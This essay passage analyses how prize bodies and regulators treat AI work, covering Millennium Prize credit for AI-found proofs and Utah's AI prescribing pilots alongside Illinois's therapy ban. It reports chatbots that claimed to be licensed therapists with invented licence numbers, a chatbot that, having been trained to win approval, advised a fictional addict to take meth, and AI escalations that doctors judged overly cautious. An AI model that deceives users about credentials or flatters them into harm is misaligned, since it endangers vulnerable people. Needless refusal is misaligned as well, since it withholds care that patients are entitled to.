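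The arrangement also raises concerns: OpenAI decides for itself what to withdraw, outside mathematicians cannot question the model because the company has not released it, and nobody has promised to answer questions about the 372nd problem in ten years' time. An editor could reasonably accept a company as the accountable party if it made that promise and named a contact who could keep it, without anyone having to pretend that a person wrote the paper.

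People appear in the manuscripts as cited sources. In *Cited by AGI*, DePue counted 9,399 human authors in 16,576 references. Osamu Fujino had the most citations, 120, and Terence Tao had 103. Citations acknowledge the mathematics that the model built on, but they do much less for a career than authorship does. A young mathematician whose problem is among the 372 has lost the chance to solve it first and may only be cited.

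*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Someone still has to work out which results matter, find the ideas in the proofs and explain them to others. Under the ICMJE's criteria, a person who did all this for one manuscript might still not qualify as an author of the original result, because the model had already designed and carried out the argument.

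## The Millennium Prizes after AI proofs

OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts without needing a journal's approval, but a proof normally has to appear in a refereed journal before it can win a Millennium Prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, announced these prizes in 2000 for seven unsolved problems, at $1 million each. The Poincaré and Hodge conjectures are about shapes, the Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, and P versus NP is about the limits of computing. The Navier–Stokes problem is about the flow of fluids, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is about the solutions of certain equations, and the Yang–Mills problem is about elementary particles (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). By the end of 2025 mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture. AI systems played a leading part in solving two more in 2026, and Clay has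 to decide who, if anyone, should get the money.

### What the 2018 rules require

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) sets four conditions. A complete solution must answer the questions in the official description of the problem and appear in a suitable publication, normally a refereed one "of worldwide repute" with named editors. At least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution.

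The Clay Mathematics Institute does not accept submissions for the prizes, according to its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018). Any plausible solution will be "effectively unmissable", according to the full rules. To judge whether a solution has gained acceptance, Clay may look at the articles, conferences and awards that deal with it. If Clay then thinks the solution deserves detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the field.

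If a journal published one of the new proofs in June 2027, Clay could not consider it before June 2029, and the committee would then need time to review it. For the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between Grigori Perelman's first online paper in 2002 and the prize in 2010.

Clay could start the two-year wait sooner. Its rules let it relax its requirements for the publication if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct, and a successful computer check is about the best evidence they could have. If Clay accepted a proof that its author posted online on 20 November 2026, the two years would end on 20 November 2028. Clay could make the wait shorter than two years only by changing the rules, which it may do at any time.

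Under Clay's rules, "any person" except Clay's own insiders may receive a prize. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot receive one, but no clause requires a person to have found the proof. A company might qualify, because the eligibility clause defines insiders by a section of the US tax code that counts some corporations as persons. The drafters seem to have had human beings in mind, though, since a prize may go to "multiple solvers of a Problem or their heirs", and companies have no heirs. Judge Millett made a similar argument about heirs in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, but she was interpreting an Act that only Congress could change, whereas Clay can rewrite its rules.

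Journals impose a stricter human-authorship rule by requiring people to sign a paper and answer for it, so a proof that nobody will sign fails Clay's first condition. Mathematicians traditionally expect more than a signature. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations based on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, recommends that authors understand the argument in their paper and verify it themselves.

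Clay may also make no award if it cannot determine whether a solution is correct, who deserves the credit or whether a prize is appropriate. It could reconsider if new information emerged, but only after another two years. It does not explain its decisions to the people whose solutions it has judged, and it keeps its deliberations confidential for 50 years. Other prize committees might therefore not learn why Clay granted or refused a prize for AI-generated work.

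### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the speed of a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can become infinite at some point. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can.

OpenAI put groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, giving different groups different versions of each question. About 100 agents first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also used their coding tool, Codex, to gather the best insights from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began, and another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language for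 computer-checked proofs. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took this as a sign that the company doubted its proof met the criteria, because the proof applies an outside force to the fluid. That seems wrong, because the official description includes versions of the problem with a smooth outside force, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote it, told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled "that the problem was solved". OpenAI's statement also has little formal effect, because nobody can claim a Millennium Prize. The company could still turn down the money, or delay an award by not sending the paper to a journal.

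The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released several results, including a breakdown of the Euler equations under a smooth outside force. OpenAI acknowledges that it started work after hearing a rumour that it later traced to the two, and it accepts that they obtained the Euler result first. Buckmaster says that OpenAI staff, as part of a proposed sequence of announcements, also offered to say that he and Alpöge deserved the Clay prize, and that he refused.

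The more serious question is whether OpenAI's system benefited from their unpublished work. Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on them and got no answer, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. OpenAI first wrote that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later, it said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's prompts of the previous two months to have influenced the system. That denial covers August, when Buckmaster and Alpöge made their main advance, but outsiders can't check it. The Next Web points out that a computer can confirm that a proof is correct but not where its ideas came from.

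On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao described on his blog that month. The official problem description should cover this result too, because it lets the solver choose any force, including zero. The prize problem therefore has two solutions, and Clay's rules don't require the prize to go to the first. Clay could pass over OpenAI's proof and honour the later one, whose authors are people it can name.

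### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below a given number, and the hypothesis puts a tight limit on how far the true count can differ from the estimate.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge described the work. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Then, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The new proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, which relies on a kind of repetition that is hard to find among whole numbers. The ideas from the simplified setting led them to try a chain of constructions called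 theta lifts in place of this repetition, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge thought this one line would astonish other mathematicians.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. But *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge had released the proof only as code, with no paper to explain it. Reading the 250,000-page written version at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years.

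| Clay's condition | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers the official question | Yes, with and without an outside force | Yes |
| Suitable publication | Papers and code online; no journal yet | Code online; no paper yet |
| Earliest end of the two years | September 2028 for OpenAI's proof, if Clay accepts online release | November 2028, on the same assumption |
| General acceptance | Computer-checked; mathematicians are studying the ideas | Computer-checked; understanding has barely begun |

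### Whether somebody has to understand the proof

In its first statement, dated 10 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute hoped that the Navier–Stokes work would bring waves of new human understanding. After the Riemann proof, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, predicted an arduous journey from Alpöge's announcement to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It also said that the principles behind the rules concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

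The word "required" is surprising because the 2018 rules call for general acceptance and do not mention understanding. In 2018 it was reasonable to assume that mathematicians would accept a major proof only after experts had understood it, but with computer checking they can now be confident that the Riemann hypothesis is true before anyone can explain why.

Prize committees have faced a milder version of this problem before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. Three years later they shared the Fulkerson Prize, a leading award in discrete mathematics. The committee did not require a proof that people could check by hand. But Appel and Haken had designed the argument themselves and could explain its strategy.

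Clay has the sole power to interpret its rules, so it can require that a proof be understood, but it is harder to say who must understand it. STOC uses videos to test authors' understanding, and *Responsible Release* also treats understanding as an author's duty. Clay's rules and statements instead place the requirement on the audience, since mathematicians in general have to accept the proof. On that reading, Alpöge could win without being able to explain every step, as long as enough other people eventually could.

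The Poincaré award gives this reading some support. Perelman posted terse papers and never published them in a journal, and several teams of mathematicians wrote out the details over the following years. Clay gave the prize to Perelman, not to the people who had explained his proof. But Perelman clearly understood the proof, so the case doesn't show whether Clay would reward someone who didn't understand their own.

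Asking the audience to understand the proof creates a problem about credit. Clay expects the people who make the Riemann proof intelligible to do very hard work, but its rules provide only for contributors whose insights came before the solution. Their best hope of a share would be to find a much shorter proof and publish it as a separate solution. Clay could choose theirs because the first solution doesn't automatically win. For the same reason, it could honour an entirely human proof. Geekweek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* (2026) reports on a 940-page manuscript about the hypothesis, produced by 12 years of traditional work. According to Mowshowitz, one of the manuscript's creators, Alessandro Masullo, says it is far from ready.

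AI could supply much of the understanding that Clay wants. A model could shorten the proof, write a textbook about it and answer students' questions, and nothing in Clay's rules requires explanations to come from people. Alpöge expects the argument to become massively simpler, perhaps immediately. If mathematicians could then use its ideas on a new problem, or explain why it fails without a key assumption, they would understand it, even if an AI had taught them.

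In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), Oxford mathematician András Juhász admits that he fears for his job, but argues that the aim should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI systems make the discoveries. He thinks mathematicians should protect the human ability to explore the subject, but should not keep problems unsolved just to preserve a familiar way of working.

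Many of his colleagues are more worried. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and their field (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). They argued that solving problems is only a means to conceptual understanding, and that producing true statements ever faster could destroy the soil in which new ideas grow, according to the Korean news site iNews24. This is a serious concern about how young mathematicians will learn to think, but withholding a $1 million prize once a proof exists would do little to address it.

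Clay can therefore reasonably wait until a proof is understood before awarding a prize, but the need for understanding is a weak reason to refuse a prize for a proof that AI found. If AI systems become as good at explaining proofs as they are at finding them, requiring understanding may not extend the wait beyond the two years that the rules already impose.

### Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng

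Under its rules, Clay will give "special attention" to whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior to the solution". If it does, Clay may mention the earlier work in the prize citation or include its author in the award.

The obvious candidates for Navier–Stokes are Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. Most specialists used computer simulations to look for breakdowns. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, which Córdoba supervised, Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that needed no computers. The two combine an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, so that the whole breaks down. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. Each layer needed only a smooth outside force, but the forces added up to a rough one, and the prize problem allows only smooth forces. According to Quanta Magazine, what remained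 was to keep the combined force smooth, and both AI-assisted teams appear to have done so.

Almost everyone involved agrees that OpenAI's paper draws heavily on the pair's earlier work. Fefferman called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) adds a third name, Fan Zheng, and notes that OpenAI's paper cites work by all three and follows a closely related strategy. The evidence for Zheng is weaker because Buckmaster and Fefferman named only the other two, so Clay would have to examine what each paper contributed.

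To decide whether the earlier work was crucial, Clay should ask whether this particular proof relied on it, which its experts can judge by reading the papers. A system that settled an Euler problem in about 50 hours might have found another route, but a sufficiently capable system could rediscover almost any idea. If that possibility counted against earlier work, no earlier insight would ever be crucial and the clause would have no effect.

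A mathematics blogger, theHigherGeometer (2026), imagined the whole prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, since Clay cannot give it to an AI. But the clause allows Clay to include earlier authors in an award, which implies that somebody else is receiving one for the solution. Clay could stretch the wording, but it would be easier to use the unforced proof, recognize Buckmaster and Alpöge as the solvers, and have the earlier mathematicians share the prize with them.

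There is a strong reason to be generous with credit. Clay gave the Poincaré prize to Perelman alone, and he declined it because it left out Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own achievement, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

For the Riemann hypothesis, Stepanov's argument is an obvious earlier insight. But according to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's own timeline of the project begins with a result on a "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI announced on 6 October. If a model found that result and the proof depends crucially on it, the clause's "author of prior work" may not be a person. Clay could still name the result in the citation, since the rules restrict only who receives the prize.

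### Those who directed the system, those who built it, or no one

The people who directed the AI have the most natural claim, because they chose the problem and steered the search. Alpöge's claim is much stronger than that of OpenAI's staff. He supplied the plan that joined two ideas and recognised which setting it needed. The OpenAI team chose the problem, decided where to put the computing power and passed insights between groups of agents. Daily Baltic reports that the mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute as experts in the subject. The team managed the research skilfully, but a funding agency that makes equally good choices doesn't become an author of the theorems it pays for.

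The model's builders can argue that the proofs would not exist without them, and that creating a system capable of such proofs is a greater achievement than any single proof. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry seems to support them. Half of it went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. That half recognized people who built AlphaFold, not the system itself or the biologists who entered the sequences. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins.

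The Nobel Prize for AlphaFold is a limited precedent for awarding a Millennium Prize to the developers of an AI model. Under Alfred Nobel's will, the chemistry prize is for the most important "discovery or improvement", which can include a new method of prediction, while Clay pays for the solution of a named problem. AlphaFold's designers also aimed to solve one scientific problem and built knowledge of proteins into the system, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic built general-purpose models that happened to be good enough at mathematics. If developers got the credit for whatever such models prove, the same few companies could collect most future mathematics prizes.

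The builders would also be hard to identify. AlphaFold's main paper had 34 authors, and the Nobel committee honoured two of them. A frontier model depends on many more people, as well as on the mathematicians whose work the developers used to train it.

The Nobel comparison is more useful on the question of understanding. Scientists could not follow how AlphaFold arrived at each protein shape, but they could check its predictions against experiments, and the Nobel committee did not treat the lack of an explanation as an obstacle. Chemists mainly wanted the shapes, while many mathematicians say they want the reasons more than the answer, so Clay has better grounds for waiting than the Nobel committee had.

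Finally, the Clay Mathematics Institute could award the money to nobody. It said that one purpose of the prizes was to recognise achievements "of historic magnitude". If a machine supplied the decisive steps, one can argue that no person achieved enough to deserve $1 million, and that Clay would do better to spend it on mathematicians who are trying to understand the proofs. This argument is reasonable for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof considered alone. It is much weaker once Clay considers the people whose strategy the proof followed, and weaker still for Riemann, where the proof depended on choices Alpöge made.

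Other mathematical bodies have given Clay little help with this. The European Mathematical Society said only that questions of authorship and credit "will need to be resolved", and complained that OpenAI's model was not generally accessible. The International Mathematical Union, which awards the Fields Medal, has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which calls for the problems that AI creates in mathematical research to be addressed. An AI cannot win the medal for now, because it honours a mathematician under 40 for a body of work. Geekweek reports that Clay's president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that discussions were continuing and Clay had not yet decided.

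The current rules would allow a fair result. For Navier–Stokes, Clay could divide the prize between Buckmaster, Alpöge and the earlier mathematicians, and credit OpenAI's system in the citation. For Riemann, it could pay Alpöge and name Claude in the citation. The Riemann award would be harder to defend if Alpöge had only typed the question, and a future winner may do no more than that. Several of the remaining problems could each be solved with a single prompt before Clay has finished with these two, so Clay would be wise to decide soon whether a solver must have contributed an idea.

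## Medical and therapy licences in Utah and Illinois

Officials who license doctors and therapists have less time to decide than the Clay Mathematics Institute, which can spend years on a prize without harming anyone. People are already asking AI systems for treatment, and either a careless permission or a needless ban can hurt patients. Utah has waived parts of its licensing law so that companies can try AI prescribing under supervision. Illinois has forbidden AI to conduct therapy.

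### What a medical licence does

A licence is meant to show that its holder is competent. American doctors must finish medical school, pass a three-part national examination and train under supervision before they can practise alone. Utah requires its licensing officials to set qualifications, provide a fair examination and define unprofessional conduct. A licence also sets a scope of practice, the acts its holder may perform, so a dentist may pull a tooth but not remove an appendix.

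Once a doctor is licensed, Utah can fine them for unprofessional conduct and, in serious cases, suspend or revoke the licence. The fine schedule in the *Utah Administrative Code* sets fines of $500 to $1,500 for a first offence and up to $10,000 for a second. The Utah Legislature also defines discipline by another state's regulator as unprofessional conduct, so a doctor who is struck off elsewhere can't simply move to Utah and practise there.

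Patients can also sue for malpractice. That right comes from ordinary negligence law, but licensing makes it easier to use because there is a named person whose conduct a court can compare with a competent doctor's.

Utah's trials let companies use an unlicensed AI system to prescribe for a limited time without risking punishment for unlawful practice.

### Prescription renewals and acne treatment in Utah

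Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and authorised it to waive particular rules for companies testing AI. In January 2026 the state announced that the start-up Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the first programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

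The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, describes the procedure for renewing a prescription. A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, what side effects and allergies they have, what else they take, and whether they have had the necessary laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

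The list has about 190 drugs. Most are routine treatments for high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and allergies, but it also includes antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs were excluded, but "painkillers" must mean addictive ones, since ibuprofen and naproxen are on the list.

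Nolla Health's trial, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further by letting the AI write the first prescription. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* explains that patients pay $4.99, give their medical history and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. The system maps the skin, recommends a treatment for mild to moderate acne and checks on the patient every week. It can choose only drugs that are applied to the skin. Anyone who needs a pill, or who doesn't improve, goes to one of the company's clinicians.

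In both trials, doctors check less as the number of patients grows. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports Nolla's three stages.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the AI does | Renews existing prescriptions | Writes first prescriptions for acne |
| A doctor approves each prescription before the pharmacy gets it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
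| A doctor reviews each prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| After that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals, monthly | A weekly sample |

The later stages are a little uncertain. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the second stage would cover roughly the next 500 patients, ending at about the 600th. Doctronic has described its second stage as a 10 per cent sample, although its agreement requires doctors to review every case.

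These are small numbers for judging safety. If none of Nolla's first 100 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3 per cent. That may be tolerable for acne cream, where serious harm is unlikely and the company says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but it would not be for blood thinners. Even after 250 patients without serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent.

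Utah has also approved a trial in which an AI from the company Legion Health renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. DevStyler reports that the AI can't change doses or handle antipsychotics.

### Who answers for a bad prescription

In its agreement with Doctronic, Utah promises not to punish the company for unlawful practice as long as the company keeps to the terms. The state also promises not to discipline the doctor whose name appears on a prescription renewal, if that doctor did nothing else and had no contact with the patient.

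The second promise is odd because a pharmacist receives a prescription with a licensed doctor's name on it, but the doctor may have made no decision and risks no professional penalty. A scientist who signs an AI-written paper at least agrees to answer for it. It is also unclear whether a doctor who reviews a renewal in the first stage gets the same protection.

Patients keep their right to sue. Nolla faces a stricter rule on this point. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI.

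The law professor Michelle Mello, who analysed the trial in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), still found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. The agreement preserves any existing remedies but doesn't settle whether a court should compare the AI with a competent doctor, as in a malpractice case, or look for a defect, as with a faulty machine. Utah officials later told the medical board that they had updated the terms to clarify liability.

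Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason, so it can withdraw the AI's permission more easily than it can revoke a doctor's licence. A doctor facing the loss of a licence is entitled to a hearing.

### What the first five months showed

In May 2026, Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months, when a doctor still had to approve every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When a second doctor looked at the disputed cases, at least one of the two approved in 97 per cent. The AI escalated the other 28 per cent of cases, and doctors thought 31 per cent of these escalations were overly cautious.

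For every 1,000 requests, that comes to about 720 recommended renewals, including 65 in which the first doctor wanted more information and 22 in which neither doctor was satisfied. About 87 patients also waited for a doctor unnecessarily. If Doctronic stopped checking in advance and the system stayed the same, the 65 renewals would go out without anyone asking for more information, and a later sample of 5 to 10 per cent would find only a few of them.

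The State of Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with one another. The 97 per cent figure is biased upwards, though, because second opinions were sought only when the first doctor had not approved, so they could only raise it.

The published percentages come from reviews by Doctronic's own doctors, who worked from information the AI had collected and so couldn't notice a symptom it had failed to ask about. The percentages also measure agreement, not patient outcomes. Seven months after the announcement, the trial was still in its first stage, which was supposed to end after 250 patients, so either few people had used it or the state was slow to let it move to the next stage.

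The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the trial, recorded no serious safety incidents. The company had rated its disagreements with doctors as no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found ways someone might abuse the system, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

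Before the trial, Doctronic compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care cases. The treatment plans matched in 99.2 per cent of them, which helped persuade the state to proceed. That figure is less relevant than the 91 per cent, because urgent care for a new complaint differs from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

### The medical profession's objections

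On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's trial immediately. They had learned of the trial only after it began. They argued that every prescription renewal requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

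The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, several medical professionals had vetted the plan, and the board's role was only advisory. This was a good answer about the first stage, but the board was worried about the third stage.

The board was right that some renewals need thought. The correct dose of apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list, depends partly on the patient's age, weight and kidneys. But in its letter the board compared the AI with an ideal doctor. Doctronic points out in its application that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and an AI that asks about side effects every time may be more careful than that. Doctronic also notes that even before AI, Utah let nurse practitioners,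 pharmacists and others prescribe because doctors were overstretched.

The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected that agreement between the AI and reviewing doctors does not by itself show that the AI is safe without them. This is correct, because the doctors' review keeps the disagreements from causing harm. The consumer group Public Citizen called the programme a dangerous first step, while Lance Downing, a doctor at Stanford, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that he found the task neither especially risky nor impressive.

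The board accused the other side of financial motives without mentioning its own members' interest in protecting doctors' incomes. But Utah changed its practice after the complaint. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the AI should have access to patients' health records, and the state later reported tighter requirements on records. It also removed one drug from the list, began an independent evaluation and set up a working group with the board. Board members then helped to develop Nolla's trial, and the state could easily have consulted them in 2025.

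### The therapy bans in Illinois and Nevada

Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. The law firm Hooper Lundy describes it as one of the first laws to explicitly prohibit the use of AI in therapeutic decisions.

The Illinois law lets licensed therapists use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping notes and tracking clients' progress. They need written consent if the AI records or transcribes a session. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, but it may not make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. No company may offer therapy in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

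The Illinois rule is stricter than a status rule, which would let a licensed therapist use a chatbot to treat clients. Illinois prohibits this even if the therapist reads every message.

Nevada had passed a similar law two months earlier. California took a much lighter approach, with a law in force since January 2026.

| State | What the law forbids | What it leaves open | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
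| Illinois | AI therapy, even under a therapist's supervision | Office work, notes, reviewed treatment plans; self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | Offering AI as a provider of mental health care; professionals using it to treat patients directly | Administrative work | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| California | Wording or design that implies an AI holds a health licence or that a licensed person is giving the care | Health advice from an AI that doesn't pose as a professional | Action by the licensing boards, which can count each use separately |

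Supporters of such laws cited cases involving teenagers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. The American Psychological Association told federal regulators about his death and about a 17-year-old in Texas who had become violent towards his parents. Both boys had talked to characters that claimed to be qualified therapists or psychologists. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups complained that therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's platforms claimed to be licensed, and that some gave invented licence numbers.

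Illinois officials also cited a chatbot that advised a fictional recovering addict to take "a small hit of meth". Researchers had trained that chatbot to win its users' approval. The example is a fair warning about the risks of optimising for customer satisfaction, but weak evidence about products designed for therapy.

The false claims are the strongest part of the case, and California's law addresses them directly. Illinois's ban fits the evidence less well because it applies most clearly to companies that openly sell therapy, while the boys were using an entertainment product. The makers of Ash, an app designed for mental health support, withdrew it from Illinois and complained that the law left other chatbots unregulated. People in Illinois can still discuss depression with a general chatbot, which may have been tested less for that purpose.

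Opponents of a ban also ask what people will do instead. More than 120 million Americans live in areas with too few mental health professionals. Nicholas Jacobson, a psychologist at Dartmouth College who works on AI therapy, has said there are about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety in the country for each available provider. A ban may protect some of them, because a harmful chatbot is worse than none, but it doesn't give any of them a therapist. A legislature that bans the product ought to have evidence that using it does more harm than going without treatment.

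Utah regulated these chatbots instead. Since May 2025, mental health chatbots have had to disclose that they are AI, and their operators may not sell users' health information. A company that adopts and files a detailed safety policy gains a defence if the state accuses it of practising without a licence.

### What trials can show about doing without the licence holder

Michael Heinz and colleagues in Jacobson's group ran the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapist, published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group. Anxiety scores fell by 2.3 points in the Therabot group and 0.1 in the waiting-list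 group. Participants rated their relationship with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it shows that the chatbot was better than nothing for these patients, but not that it is as good as a therapist. For people who can't find a therapist, the comparison with nothing is the one that matters. Staff read the conversations and had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had said, which is roughly one intervention for every four users. The study is good evidence for supervised AI therapy, which Illinois forbids, and poor evidence for unsupervised AI therapy. Therabot used models that are now very old, and a current one might need far fewer corrections, but this would have to be measured.

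In a 2025 study, the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI tested AI in a different role, as a tool that read clinicians' notes during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, and only some of the clinicians had the tool. Independent doctors who examined a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say afterwards that they felt better.

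A human clinician examined every patient in the Nairobi study and could ignore the AI's warnings, so the study doesn't show whether regulators should remove the clinician. It is more useful for deciding scope of practice. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for fewer years than doctors. If AI prevents many of their errors, a state short of doctors could let nurses and pharmacists do more with AI assistance, and a licence holder would still care for each patient.

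Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing AI working alone. At a Boston hospital, Google's system AMIE interviewed 100 patients by text before their primary care appointments while a doctor watched. The doctor never had to stop a conversation, and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases. Assessors who didn't know which plans came from the AI rated its diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans as similar to the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. However, AMIE didn't treat any patients, and a study of 100 people is too small to detect rare dangerous errors.

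In the other, less encouraging study, published in *Nature Medicine*, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The chatbots identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when the researchers gave them the full description. People using the same chatbots identified one in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, and did no better than people without a chatbot. The chatbot users left out important details, or didn't recognise the right answer among several suggestions.

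This supports the American Medical Association's doubts about patients consulting chatbots. The participants were imagining their symptoms and the models were from 2024, so current systems may well do better. The failure also came more from the conversation than from gaps in medical knowledge, and Doctronic and Nolla avoid much of this problem by asking a fixed set of questions and requiring photographs. A state that lets a service operate without a doctor should therefore test the whole service with real patients, because a model's exam score is a poor guide to how well the service will work for them.

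None of these four studies let an AI treat patients without a clinician able to intervene. A trial to test this would randomly assign thousands of patients to AI-only renewals or to their usual doctor and compare hospital admissions, side effects and missed doses. Utah could run one once Doctronic reaches its third stage. For now, the argument for requiring a human prescriber on grounds of competence rests more on the lack of such a trial than on evidence that doctors would do better. That argument is weakest for routine renewals and mild acne, and strongest for suicidal patients, who are the hardest to include in a trial.

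### Licensing the AI itself

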